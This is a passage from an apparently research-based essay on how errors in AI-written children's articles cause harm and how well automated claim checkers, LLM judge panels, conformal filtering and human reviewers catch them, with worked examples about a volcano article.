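*Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites research finding that feedback that approves a student's wrong answer is especially harmful, because students find this error harder to detect. An article can likewise confirm a misconception that a child already holds. Many children think that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the sun, so the sentence in the table that says this would seem obviously right to them.

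Readers' complaints are a poor guide to harm. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) found that students mostly described invented citations and facts, and attributes this to the difficulty of spotting flawed reasoning without knowing the subject. A publisher that ranks problems by the number of complaints would fix wrong dates first and might never hear about a wrong explanation.

Bad safety advice ranks highest because a reader who acts on it once can suffer permanent harm. None of the memory experiments above tested this kind of claim. Chemists know that bleach mixed with an acidic cleaner gives off toxic chlorine gas, and doctors know what an overdose does, but how often children act on what they read in an article is unknown. Because the injuries are so severe, it seems right to assume that some will. This category also includes omissions, such as the volcano article that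 leaves out pyroclastic flows.

Unlike the other mistakes, false statements about people can harm someone who never read the article. A child can repeat a false claim that the mayor went to prison even after forgetting where she heard it. The illusory truth effect gives some reason to fear that a slur against a group becomes more believable each time a child encounters it, but Fazio and Sherry used statements about nature, and repetition may affect attitudes to people differently. Experiments can't settle whether damage to a reputation is worse than a mild stomach illness, because that is a value judgement.

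All four kinds can appear on the same page. An article on volcanoes may give the date of an eruption, explain why magma rises, advise people what to do about falling ash, and blame a named official for a late evacuation.

### What limits the harm

Children forget most single facts that they read once, whether true or false, so forgetting reduces both the harm and the benefit of an article. It changes the balance between them only if children remember false facts better or worse than true ones. In the most encouraging result from this research, the younger children in Fazio and Marsh's study gained from the true facts without repeating the false ones.

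Teachers, parents and other books correct some mistakes. They are more likely to correct a wrong idea about the seasons than a false detail about a mineral, because schools teach the seasons. But teachers have false beliefs too. In a survey published in 2012, 48% of teachers in Great Britain and 46% in the Netherlands believed that people use only ten per cent of their brains.

A child who finds no article on a subject may also end up with a worse source, which is part of the argument for covering neglected subjects. Scientific American reports that YouTube shows children AI-generated videos that contain questionable claims and are often presented as educational. An article with one false claim in a hundred is probably better than those videos, but it helps only if the child reads it instead of watching one, and search results may include both.

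### The effect nobody has measured

The biggest gap concerns the most likely situation, in which a child reads a lot of text that is almost all true. Suppose she reads two articles a week for 40 weeks, with 150 claims in each. That makes 12,000 claims in a year, and if one in a hundred is false, she reads 120 false ones. If she remembers 5% of what she reads, true or false, she ends the year with 594 new true beliefs and six false ones. The 5% is invented, and a different figure would change both totals in proportion. Six wrong dates would hardly matter, but a wrong idea about how electricity works may make her struggle with physics for years.

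The experiments can't show whether this picture is right, because they used far more errors, with half of Ruby's statements false. Rare errors could be less harmful than these results suggest, because the child can compare them with the true sentences around them. They could also be more harmful, because a source that is nearly always right gives her no reason to make that comparison.

Researchers could study the effect of undetected mistakes without deliberately teaching children false facts, by using errors that publishers have already made. When a publisher discovers an error on a popular page, researchers could ask pupils who read it, and similar pupils who didn't, what they believe about that point. The difference between the groups would give a first estimate of how many readers the error misled, and the researchers could then tell both groups the right answer.

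## Can automated checks replace a reviewer?

An automated check could spare children such misconceptions at little cost if it found nearly every error and left true claims alone. The best published checkers fall well short. Given the source text, they find about three quarters of unsupported claims and wrongly reject almost a fifth of supported ones. They are accurate enough to save a reviewer hours of work on an article, but not to replace her.

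### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose the volcano article contains this paragraph, with one planted error:

> Krakatoa's eruption in 1883 killed about 36,000 people. Tambora, another Indonesian volcano, had erupted in 1815. It was a smaller eruption, but its gases cooled the whole planet, and 1816 became known as the year without a summer.

Tambora's eruption was in fact much larger. It threw out more than 100 cubic kilometres of material, against about 20 for Krakatoa.

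The software first splits the paragraph into about eight claims. It could drop "It was a smaller eruption" as a lead-in to the cooling, and then no later step would test it. It could also split the cooling and the year without a summer into separate claims, and then no later step would test whether one caused the other.

Next, the software restores the context that each claim lost in the split, because "it was a smaller eruption" means nothing alone. Here "it" refers to Tambora, so the claim should become "Tambora's eruption was smaller than Krakatoa's", which is false. But if the software takes "it" to mean Krakatoa, the claim becomes "Krakatoa's eruption was smaller than Tambora's", which is true, and the check passes a false sentence in an article for children.

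Then the software searches for evidence. A page about Tambora may never mention Krakatoa, so the software may need a second page to check the claim. If it stops after one, at best it can report that the evidence is insufficient.

A model now compares the claim with the evidence. If the search found only a page saying that Krakatoa made one of the loudest sounds ever recorded, the model might accept this as proof that Krakatoa's eruption was the larger one. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined how leading models judge whether work meets a list of requirements. It found that they made this mistake, accepting partial evidence as complete, and that they also failed work for missing things nobody had asked for. In the volcano paragraph, the second mistake would be to reject "about 36,000 people" because the source gives 36,417.

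The comparison labels each claim as supported, refuted or having insufficient evidence. The publisher has to decide in advance what to do with claims in the last group. Publishing them lets errors through, while deleting them also removes true claims that the search failed to confirm.

Even a correct verdict can lead to a bad repair. If a model only changes "smaller" to "larger", the sentence reads "It was a larger eruption, but its gases cooled the whole planet", where the "but" no longer makes sense. If it deletes the whole sentence, children won't learn about the year without a summer from the article. A good pipeline checks the repaired text again.

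Small failure rates add up over these steps. If five steps each handle the planted error correctly 95% of the time, and a failure at any of them lets it through, the whole check catches it only 77% of the time. A complete pipeline will probably do worse than many published scores suggest, because those tests supply the claims and the text to check them against, and so measure only the comparison step.

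### Early checkers and their scores

Claim-by-claim checking became a standard method with FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023. They split biographies written by language models into short facts and measured the share that Wikipedia supported. Their automated version came within about two percentage points of the score from human annotators. But a publisher needs correct verdicts on individual claims, and an overall score can be right while many of those verdicts are wrong, because wrongly passed claims and wrongly rejected ones cancel out.

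SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, checked facts with Google searches instead of Wikipedia. It agreed with paid human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76. SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators.

These results support the claim that machines check facts better than typical people do, but the people in the comparison were crowd workers. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, found so many errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies that they did their own labelling. Outperforming annotators who make so many errors does not show that software would outperform a careful editor.

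### A panel of models for every claim

GauntletScore, a commercial system from the company that Hobbs and Hinson founded, checks every claim with two fast models from different providers. A slower third model also checks the claim unless both are confident that the source supports it. Evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree on it. The system stores every answer, so a person can trace how it reached a verdict.

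In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson published its results on LLM-AggreFact, a public test with 29,320 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a given text. Averaged over the test's 11 datasets, the system kept 81.9% of the supported claims and caught 77.2% of the unsupported ones. The mean of the two rates was 79.5%, level with the best published system, while guessing would score 50%. Hobbs and Hinson had switched off web search, so the result doesn't measure how well the system finds evidence.

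Each of the panel's two fast models, working alone, kept about 89% of the supported claims and caught about 66% of the unsupported ones. The panel caught about 11 percentage points more of the unsupported claims, but it also wrongly rejected about 7 points more of the supported ones. On a sample of the test, the third model alone scored about as well as the whole panel.

Results also varied widely with the type of text. The panel caught 91% of the unsupported claims in one set of machine-generated answers, but 33 of 57, or 58%, in summaries of long news articles. These summaries were mostly right with one wrong detail, much like a good AI draft, so 58% may be the better guide for a publisher even though it comes from few claims.

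False alarms are a bigger problem in a real article than in the test, where 22% of the claims were unsupported. Suppose an article has 150 claims, of which 1.5 are false on average, and the system treats true and false claims as it treated supported and unsupported ones in the test. It would catch 1.2 of the false claims and flag 27 true ones, so only about one flag in 24 would point to a real error.

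A publisher that automatically deleted every flagged claim would lose almost a fifth of the article to remove about one mistake. A reviewer who spent four minutes on each flagged claim would need just under two hours, compared with ten hours to check all 150 claims, but somebody would still have to tell the real errors from the false alarms.

### A report for a human editor

*Automated Textbook Auditing with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cristescu, Dumitran and colleagues, 2026) describes AI Textbook Auditor, in which several models search a textbook for errors, another model filters out likely false alarms, and a person decides on the rest. On a 283-page Romanian computer science textbook for upper-secondary pupils, the system reported 56 technical problems. An expert confirmed 35 of them (62.5%), called 13 debatable and rejected 8 (14.3%).

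The system was much more reliable at finding some kinds of error than others. All 18 of its reports of invalid programming syntax were correct, but only 8 of its 18 reports of contradictions were. It also found a wrong definition of a perfect number, with an example that worked only by coincidence. In a history textbook, it found the names of the Nobel laureates Frederick Banting and John Macleod misspelled as "F.G. Bauting and J. Meheod". An editor who didn't recognise the names could easily have missed the errors.

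A report in which most findings are real looks far better than one with a single real error in 24 flags, but the difference may come largely from what the system leaves out. It instructs the models to report only clear errors, and its filter removes more findings before the person sees them. Cristescu and colleagues did not measure how many errors the system missed, and they point out that the filter can discard real errors without anyone knowing. The models' confidence was also a poor guide to which findings were correct, so routing articles by confidence is risky.

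### How many errors does a model miss without sources?

*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* measured how many errors a model misses. The researchers planted errors in Japanese newspaper articles by changing names, dates, numbers, units and other words, then asked GPT-5.4 to mark the incorrect words without looking anything up. The model found 38.8% of the errors, and 78.7% of the words it marked were errors.

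It did much worse on 147 real mistakes that the newspaper Nikkei had later corrected. Its score, which combines the share of errors it found with the share of its flags that were correct, fell from 52.0% to 16.9%. The real mistakes may be harder to catch partly because they had already got past the newspaper's staff, while random replacements often look odd. A publisher that tests its check only with random replacements could therefore greatly overestimate how well the check works.

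GPT-5.4 was better at finding errors that were clear from the surrounding text than errors that required outside knowledge. Wrong units and misplaced zeros were comparatively easy to find because they produced obviously implausible claims, such as the world's heaviest person weighing 635 grams. A newer model with web access would presumably find more errors. These are also mistakes that people make, so in an AI-written article they mostly come from the sources.

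### When the source is wrong

A check against a source can show only that the article matches the source. If the geological survey's page misstates a mountain's height, the article will repeat the mistake and pass the check.

Selective use of a source also passes automated checks. Suppose a page explains that volcanic ash ruins crops and collapses roofs, but makes the soil fertile over centuries. If the article mentions only the fertile soil, the page supports every claim in it, and a child will think ash is harmless. Software could report which of the page's main points are missing, but every short article leaves out most of what is in its sources, so somebody has to judge which omissions matter.

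A new search for evidence can expose one bad page, but not a mistake that many pages have copied from each other. GauntletScore is designed to count evidence with a shared origin only once, but Hobbs and Hinson didn't test this because they supplied only one text per claim. Cristescu and colleagues warn that web search can also reproduce the dominant version of a disputed history. A person who approves the sources before the model writes can prevent more of these errors than a person who reads the results of the check.

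### When the checker makes the writer's mistakes

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 of them on multiple-choice questions and other tasks. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that both failed a question chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When one model graded another, it tended to accept wrong answers it would have given itself, so it overrated weaker models. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) found something similar in 18 models from six families. The more a judge's errors depended on those of the model it was judging, the more readily it approved that model's wrong answers.

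The problem is worst when a model checks its own text. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

A made-up example shows what this does to a catch rate. A checker finds 90% of the errors that an editor has planted, and the publisher expects it to find 90% of the errors in real drafts. But 40% of the writing model's errors are misconceptions that the checker shares, and it catches only 10% of those:

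Real catch rate = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

In a draft with three errors, an average of 1.26 escape instead of the expected 0.3. The publisher adds a second checker, also rated at 90%, and expects the pair to catch 99% of errors. If the second checker catches only the same tenth of the shared misconceptions as the first, the pair catches 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.1, or about 63%. Adding more checkers of this kind cannot raise the total above 64%.

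Voting panels run into a similar ceiling. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, where 0 would mean that one judge's errors told you nothing about another's. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges, for k judges with an average correlation of ρ:

Equivalent independent judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

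Hossain and colleagues report the same figure. As the number of judges k grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families amounted to about two independent votes and did not meaningfully beat the best single judge.

Still, different models don't fail on all the same items. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a panel of four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to 6 of 198 hard science questions and none of 530 maths questions. Its researchers set two of the six aside and traced the other four to conventions or shortcuts that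 all the models had learned, such as an assumption in a chemistry problem. School science has many such conventions, so shared errors may be a greater danger in children's articles than these few cases suggest.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared a second review by the same model with a review by a different one. The test material was 30 program files, technical tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Opus. Song's records of the same-model reviews are also incomplete, so the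 study is only modest evidence for mixing models.

Access to evidence probably helps more than another vote. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote often picked a wrong one. A checker that opens the statute can compare the answers with the text instead of choosing between models. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies this idea to panels that judge claims from memory. When the panel approves a claim but its judges are likely to share a blind spot, the system checks the claim against sources.

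### Deleting doubtful claims with a guarantee

A publisher can also accept that its check is imperfect and delete every claim that falls below a confidence threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto's method, conformal factuality, chooses the threshold so that it comes with a statistical guarantee. For a guarantee of 90%, it could work like this:

1. People check every claim in 99 articles from the pipeline.
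2. Software gives each claim a confidence score.
3. For each article, the publisher notes the highest score that any false claim received.
4. It sorts these 99 scores from low to high and takes the 90th as the threshold.
5. In every new article, software deletes all claims that score no higher than the threshold.

The highest-scoring false claim in a new article is equally likely to fall into any of 100 positions among the 99 earlier scores. In 90 of those positions, it scores at or below the threshold, so the software deletes it and every other false claim in the article. The method therefore guarantees that, on average, at least 90% of filtered articles will contain no false claim.

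This guarantees a limit on the article error rate, even if the confidence scores are bad. The preparation takes a lot of work, though. At 150 claims per article and four minutes per claim, checking the first 99 articles takes 990 hours, about 1% of the work of reviewing a batch of 10,000.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on biographies written by GPT-4. To score a claim, they had the model answer the same request five more times and counted how often the claim reappeared. Without the filter, fewer than a third of the biographies were free of false claims. With the filter set to a target of 80%, about 80% of the biographies were free of false claims, and about half of the original claims remained. In the biography of a Canadian journalist, for example, the filter removed his date of birth and three supposed award nominations but kept his work for a newspaper.

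The guarantee assumes that new articles come from the same source as the checked ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, deliberately broke this assumption. When they set the threshold with text from GPT-4 and applied it to text from another model, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly in maths. It fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the checked examples restored the guarantee, but many more answers were then empty. A publisher would therefore have to check new examples and reset the threshold whenever it changed its writing model or added a new kind of subject.

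The guarantee is also an average over all articles. If 90% of a catalogue is about volcanoes and 10% is about vaccines, every vaccine article could contain an error and the 90% target would still hold. Later methods, including one by Cherian and colleagues (2024) that *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) summarises, offer a guarantee for each group of texts. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves such a guarantee for its own method and warns that a valid filter may still keep too few claims to be useful.

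How much the reader can lose is clear from Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*. They had the model GPT-6 Luna research and answer questions that people had typed into Google, then filtered the answers with a target of 95%. Only 17% of the answers kept any claim at all, and only 11% of the claims survived. An empty answer counts as correct, because it contains nothing false:

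Share counted as correct = 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.89 ≈ 0.98

Most of the answers in the 98% are blank. Of the answers that still had text, 89% had no unsupported claims, up from 65% before filtering. Even the 89% may be too high, because GPT-6 Luna also judged which claims had support.

The loss was so large partly because Rehman and Yeh set each threshold with only 30 answers. At a target of 95%, the threshold is the highest score that any unsupported claim received in those 30 answers, so one confident mistake raises the threshold for every claim. More checked answers or easier questions would help. On a set of trivia questions, 51% of the answers kept at least one claim. But these were answers to single questions, and a 150-claim article gives the model many more chances to make a confident mistake.

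For a children's publisher, the most serious problem is that deleting uncertain claims can remove facts readers need. If the software has low confidence in a claim about how fast a pyroclastic flow moves, it may delete the only sentence that mentions the danger and keep the one about people walking away from lava, and the method would still count the article as a success.

### Which errors do checks catch?

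The table gives a rough judgement for each type of error. No single study has compared them all.

| Type of error | Does an automated check catch it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible number or wrong unit | Often | Common sense gives it away |
| Contradiction within the article | Often, with many false alarms | All the evidence is on the page |
| Claim that the source doesn't contain | Mostly, if the check has the source | The software can compare two texts |
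| Outdated fact | Only if the search finds a newer page | Old and new pages can both look reliable |
| Mistake copied from the source | Only with independent evidence | The article and the source agree |
| Misconception that the models share | Rarely, unless the evidence contradicts it | The writer and the checker agree |
| Misleading simplification | Unreliably | People disagree about what counts as one |
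| Omission | Rarely | There is no claim to check |

The errors that software finds most easily, such as a wrong year that conflicts with the source, often do the least harm. A check that catches 77% of all errors could therefore prevent much less than 77% of the harm. A reviewer with twenty minutes for an article should leave the dates to the software and read the explanations and safety advice, looking especially for anything a child needs to know that the article leaves out.

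## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

Reading the explanations and safety advice helps only if the reviewer notices their errors. In the two experiments closest to this work, people with relevant training caught roughly half of the errors researchers had planted. They did better when software flagged a particular claim and showed reasons to doubt it. But experiments in medicine suggest that people do much worse when software wrongly indicates that there is no problem.

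### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited reviewers who should be good at catching errors. They were PhD students in fields such as public health and environmental engineering, and all had published research as first author. Each student wrote six research questions on topics they knew well. AI research tools wrote a report on each question, and the student picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. They then judged about 40 important or doubtful claims per report as supported, contradicted or inconclusive.

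About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests. For most of these, the researchers put an error into a sentence from a report, for example by swapping cause and effect, dropping a qualifier or crediting a finding to the wrong paper. The others were narrow, true claims whose citations the researchers had confirmed. The researchers aimed for four false claims to every true one, and the final set had 120 planted errors among 143 hidden claims. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

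Working alone, the students judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, or 60.8%. Rejecting every claim unread would have scored 84%, but would have been useless as review. The 60.8% includes true claims the students accepted as well as errors they caught, so it gives only a range for the catch rate. They caught between 53% of the errors (64 of 120), if they accepted all 23 true claims, and 73% (87 of 120), if they wrongly rejected all 23. The real figure is probably nearer 53%, since the researchers had chosen true claims that were easy to confirm.

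The test was not unfair. When the students saw the answers about a month after the study, they agreed with 99.3% of them.

The students also had plenty of time. The project, including the later rounds, took more than 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, or over 25 minutes per claim. The cost estimates for reviewing a children's catalogue assumed four minutes. A claim about volcanoes is much easier to check than one about control theory, but a publisher's reviewer will have less time, and often less knowledge, than the students did.

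### When software raises the disputes

In each of three later rounds, a different AI checker judged the same claims. When it disagreed with the recorded verdict, the student compared its evidence with the existing reasons and decided which was better. The students didn't know how good each checker was, and the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, 85.3%, and then 90.9% as the checkers got stronger.

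Huang and colleagues break down the first of these rounds in percentages, which convert to the following counts.

| Student's first verdict | Checker's verdict | Hidden claims | Student right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The checker alone was right about 104 claims (73%), so the student and checker together did better than either alone. In the 63 cases where only one of them was right at first, the student ended up right in 51 (81%). These students were much better at resolving a disagreement with the checker than at finding an error unprompted.

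The table also supports an assumption behind the formula for escaped errors, that the software and the reviewer don't tend to fail on the same claims. The students got 56 claims wrong and the checker 39, so if their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 15. Both were wrong on 16. This is good news for human review, since language models share many more of their mistakes with one another. But the students committed to a verdict before they saw the checker's, and a reviewer who sees the software's verdict first may well copy its mistakes.

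Some of the students' improvement may have come from seeing the same claims again. The students went back to the same reports up to three times, and Huang and colleagues say that growing familiarity made the later rounds quicker. They describe no comparison group that rechecked the claims without a checker. Students could also have benefited from knowing which claims the checker disputed, even if its reasons were worthless.

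Repetition is unlikely to explain the whole gain. When the researchers replaced the students with language models, which had no chance to practise, a model that judged between its own verdict and another model's was also more accurate than the other model alone. So part of the gain seems to come from comparing two sets of evidence. Researchers could measure how much by sending half of the disputed claims back with the checker's reasons and the other half with only a request to look again.

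A publisher could copy the procedure without settling every dispute. In a replay of the data that sent only a random half of the disputes to the students, accuracy still reached 85.3% by the last round. But in the first round, the students corrected none of the 16 claims that the checker had also got wrong.

### Experts judging an AI's ratings

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether experts notice when an AI judge is wrong about teaching material. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, watched 12 teaching videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pace. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by two points or more. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had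 altered its scores.

The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the 26 usable planted errors. They also disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%), and larger errors more often than smaller ones.

The experts seldom changed their scores after seeing the AI's advice, whether the AI was right (17% of ratings revised) or wrong (21%). Keeping a score was usually sensible when the AI was wrong, because the experts had already made up their minds, but it meant they learned less from the AI when it was right. Reviewing an article is different, because a reviewer who doubts a sentence and does nothing lets the error through. A publisher measuring its reviewers should therefore count an error as caught only if somebody changed or stopped the text.

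The 44% applies only loosely to factual text. Ratings are matters of degree, and these experts agreed only moderately with one another, whereas a reviewer can settle most factual claims by finding a good source, which should make factual errors easier to catch. But Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that nobody could verify from the video alone, and many factual errors in text likewise can't be verified without an outside source.

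One real error in the videos resembles the errors a publisher has to catch. A lesson on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, said that DNA is copied in prophase I, the first stage of the division. The cell actually copies its DNA before the division starts. All 12 experts accepted the explanation in the first round, though one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI flagged the error. This single case shows that even a dozen experienced teachers can miss a wrong explanation if none of them knows the subject well.

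In the invented examples for volcano articles, the reviewer catches half of the errors. Judging by these two experiments, that is a reasonable guess for a careful specialist with plenty of time, but probably too high for an editor with twenty minutes.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Over-reliance on AI suggestions is the best-documented reason reviewers miss errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 45.5%.

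The abstract mentions no readings without suggestions, so some of the X-rays with wrong suggestions may have been harder. A newer experiment included readings without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report on a study published in July 2026, ten readers judged 60 cases without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. When the tool had missed a cancer, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these images slightly less closely. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, which appears to describe the same experiment.

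False alarms did not make the readers less accurate. When the tool wrongly marked something as suspicious in a healthy case, they correctly judged the case healthy 39% of the time, up from 21% when they worked alone. They seem to have questioned what the tool marked and been less careful where it marked nothing. For an article, the danger is therefore a false claim that the tool ticks or leaves unmarked, rather than a true claim that it flags by mistake.

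It isn't clear which reviewers software advice harms most. In the 2023 experiment, inexperienced radiologists followed bad suggestions most often. But *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an older study by Povyakalo and colleagues in which computer aid helped the weakest readers find 1.6 percentage points more cancers, while the six best readers found 14.5 points fewer. Both can be true, because a weak reader has more to gain from good advice but is also less able to resist bad advice. A publisher with one excellent editor might do well to withhold the software's verdicts until she has read the text.

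There is less evidence on fatigue. In a pilot for their study, Huang and colleagues noticed that people concentrated well on the first several claims and then got worse as the report went on, but they give no figures for the decline. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the 2023 experiment, shows that the readers spent less time on each X-ray as the session went on. They may have been tired or just getting used to the task.

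The rarity of errors may matter more for a publisher. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found the effect with mammograms, baggage scans and road hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as hard to reduce.

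People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If editors behave the same way, one who often finds wrong dates will get good at catching them but may still miss dangerous advice, which she rarely sees.

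Nobody in these experiments was reading an article, so applying the results to text is an inference. Reviewers may miss fewer errors in text, because an editor can go back to a sentence before she approves the page, if her workload allows it. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their answers, which suggests that many misses are hasty responses rather than failures to see.

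The published catch rates probably overstate how well reviewers do in practice, for the same reason. About two in five claims in the *DeepFact* test set were unsupported, counting both planted and natural errors, so the students had good reason to stay suspicious. If one claim in a hundred is false, an editor can read two or three short articles without encountering an error. The tutors who supervised LearnLM found a factual error in only about one draft in 700.

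### A better pipeline can make its reviewer worse

Every improvement to a pipeline makes errors rarer and gives the reviewer better grounds to trust it, so her catch rate is likely to fall as the software improves. Suppose a draft reaches her with three errors and she catches half, so 1.5 escape. The publisher adds an automated check, and now only 0.9 errors reach her. If her catch rate drops to 20%, 0.72 escape. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.)

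Readers are still better off, because even if the reviewer stopped catching any errors, 0.9 would reach them instead of 1.5. In general, if a reviewer used to catch only half of the errors, a pipeline that at least halves the number of errors can't leave readers worse off, even if the reviewer now catches none.

The reviewer used to remove 1.5 errors per article and now removes 0.18, so at £200 per article the cost of removing each error rises from about £133 to £1,111. A publisher that doesn't measure her catch rate again will also overestimate the quality of its articles, because at her old rate only 0.45 errors per article would remain. This becomes dangerous if the publisher relies on that number, for example by dropping the check on safety advice because a person reads everything anyway.

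### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effect size, g, is the difference between two average results divided by the spread of individual results; 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. People with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23).

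The effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better at the task alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe a group of experiments that found both results with the same setup. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the software. Showing people explanations or the software's confidence, two popular remedies for over-reliance, made no significant difference on average.

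Several researchers have since questioned how far this applies today. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall loss or gain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the experiments predate today's leading language models and mostly used simpler classification systems. Berger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, blame the poor results on too little attention to human learning. This matters for publishing because a reviewer who works with the same pipeline for a year could learn where it tends to fail, but only if somebody tells her which errors she missed.

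*AutoAnalysis* (2026) is an automated update of the 2024 analysis, which it describes as its team's own. It again finds that people with AI do better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 comparisons) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, from 171 comparisons). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which doctors scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

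Even when software checks facts better than human reviewers do, a publisher shouldn't necessarily remove the reviewers. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision and could overrule a correct answer. A publisher can instead require reviewers to give evidence before they dismiss a flag, but let them add objections freely. They can then remove errors the software missed, and can't easily overrule its correct answers. In the first round of disputes in *DeepFact*, the checker was more accurate than the students, yet the two combined were more accurate than either alone, contrary to the general pattern. The students had first judged the claims independently, and they saw the checker's evidence as well as its verdict.

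### What reviewers do besides finding errors

A catch rate doesn't cover the reviewer's judgement of whether an article suits its readers. An article about magma can be accurate but too hard for a twelve-year-old to follow. Software can make some of these judgements. Across all ten aspects, the AI in *EduPanel* came about as close to the experts' average score as the median expert did. When the researchers changed the intended learner from a middle-school pupil to a first-year student, its vocabulary score moved in the expected direction on 25 of 32 videos, but its pace score did so on only 15. It also scored visuals too highly. A publisher could use software to find hard words and have a person judge the diagrams and pace.

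Reviewers can also stop publication over problems that no rule covers. For example, an article on volcanoes might include a recipe for a model eruption that a child shouldn't try alone. The claim checker would pass the recipe because it is accurate, but a human reviewer might notice the danger. The reviewer needs the authority to hold the article back and must not lose pay for missing a daily target.

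Finally, someone who reads many articles can notice what they have in common. If every geology page explains plate movement with the same misleading comparison, checking one claim at a time may miss it every time, while an editor may become suspicious by the third page. None of the experiments above measured this ability. It depends on how the publisher divides the work, because one editor who reads ten geology pages is more likely to notice the repetition than ten editors who each read one.

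## How can editors review subjects they do not know?

Few publishers can employ a specialist for every subject they cover, so an editor who reviews geology pages may not be a geologist. She can still catch many false claims by comparing the page with its source, which takes less knowledge than judging whether the page is true. In one experiment, members of the public caught about three quarters of the wrong answers when they could read the source, but only about 40% when they saw a language model's explanation instead.

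### What she can check, and what needs an expert

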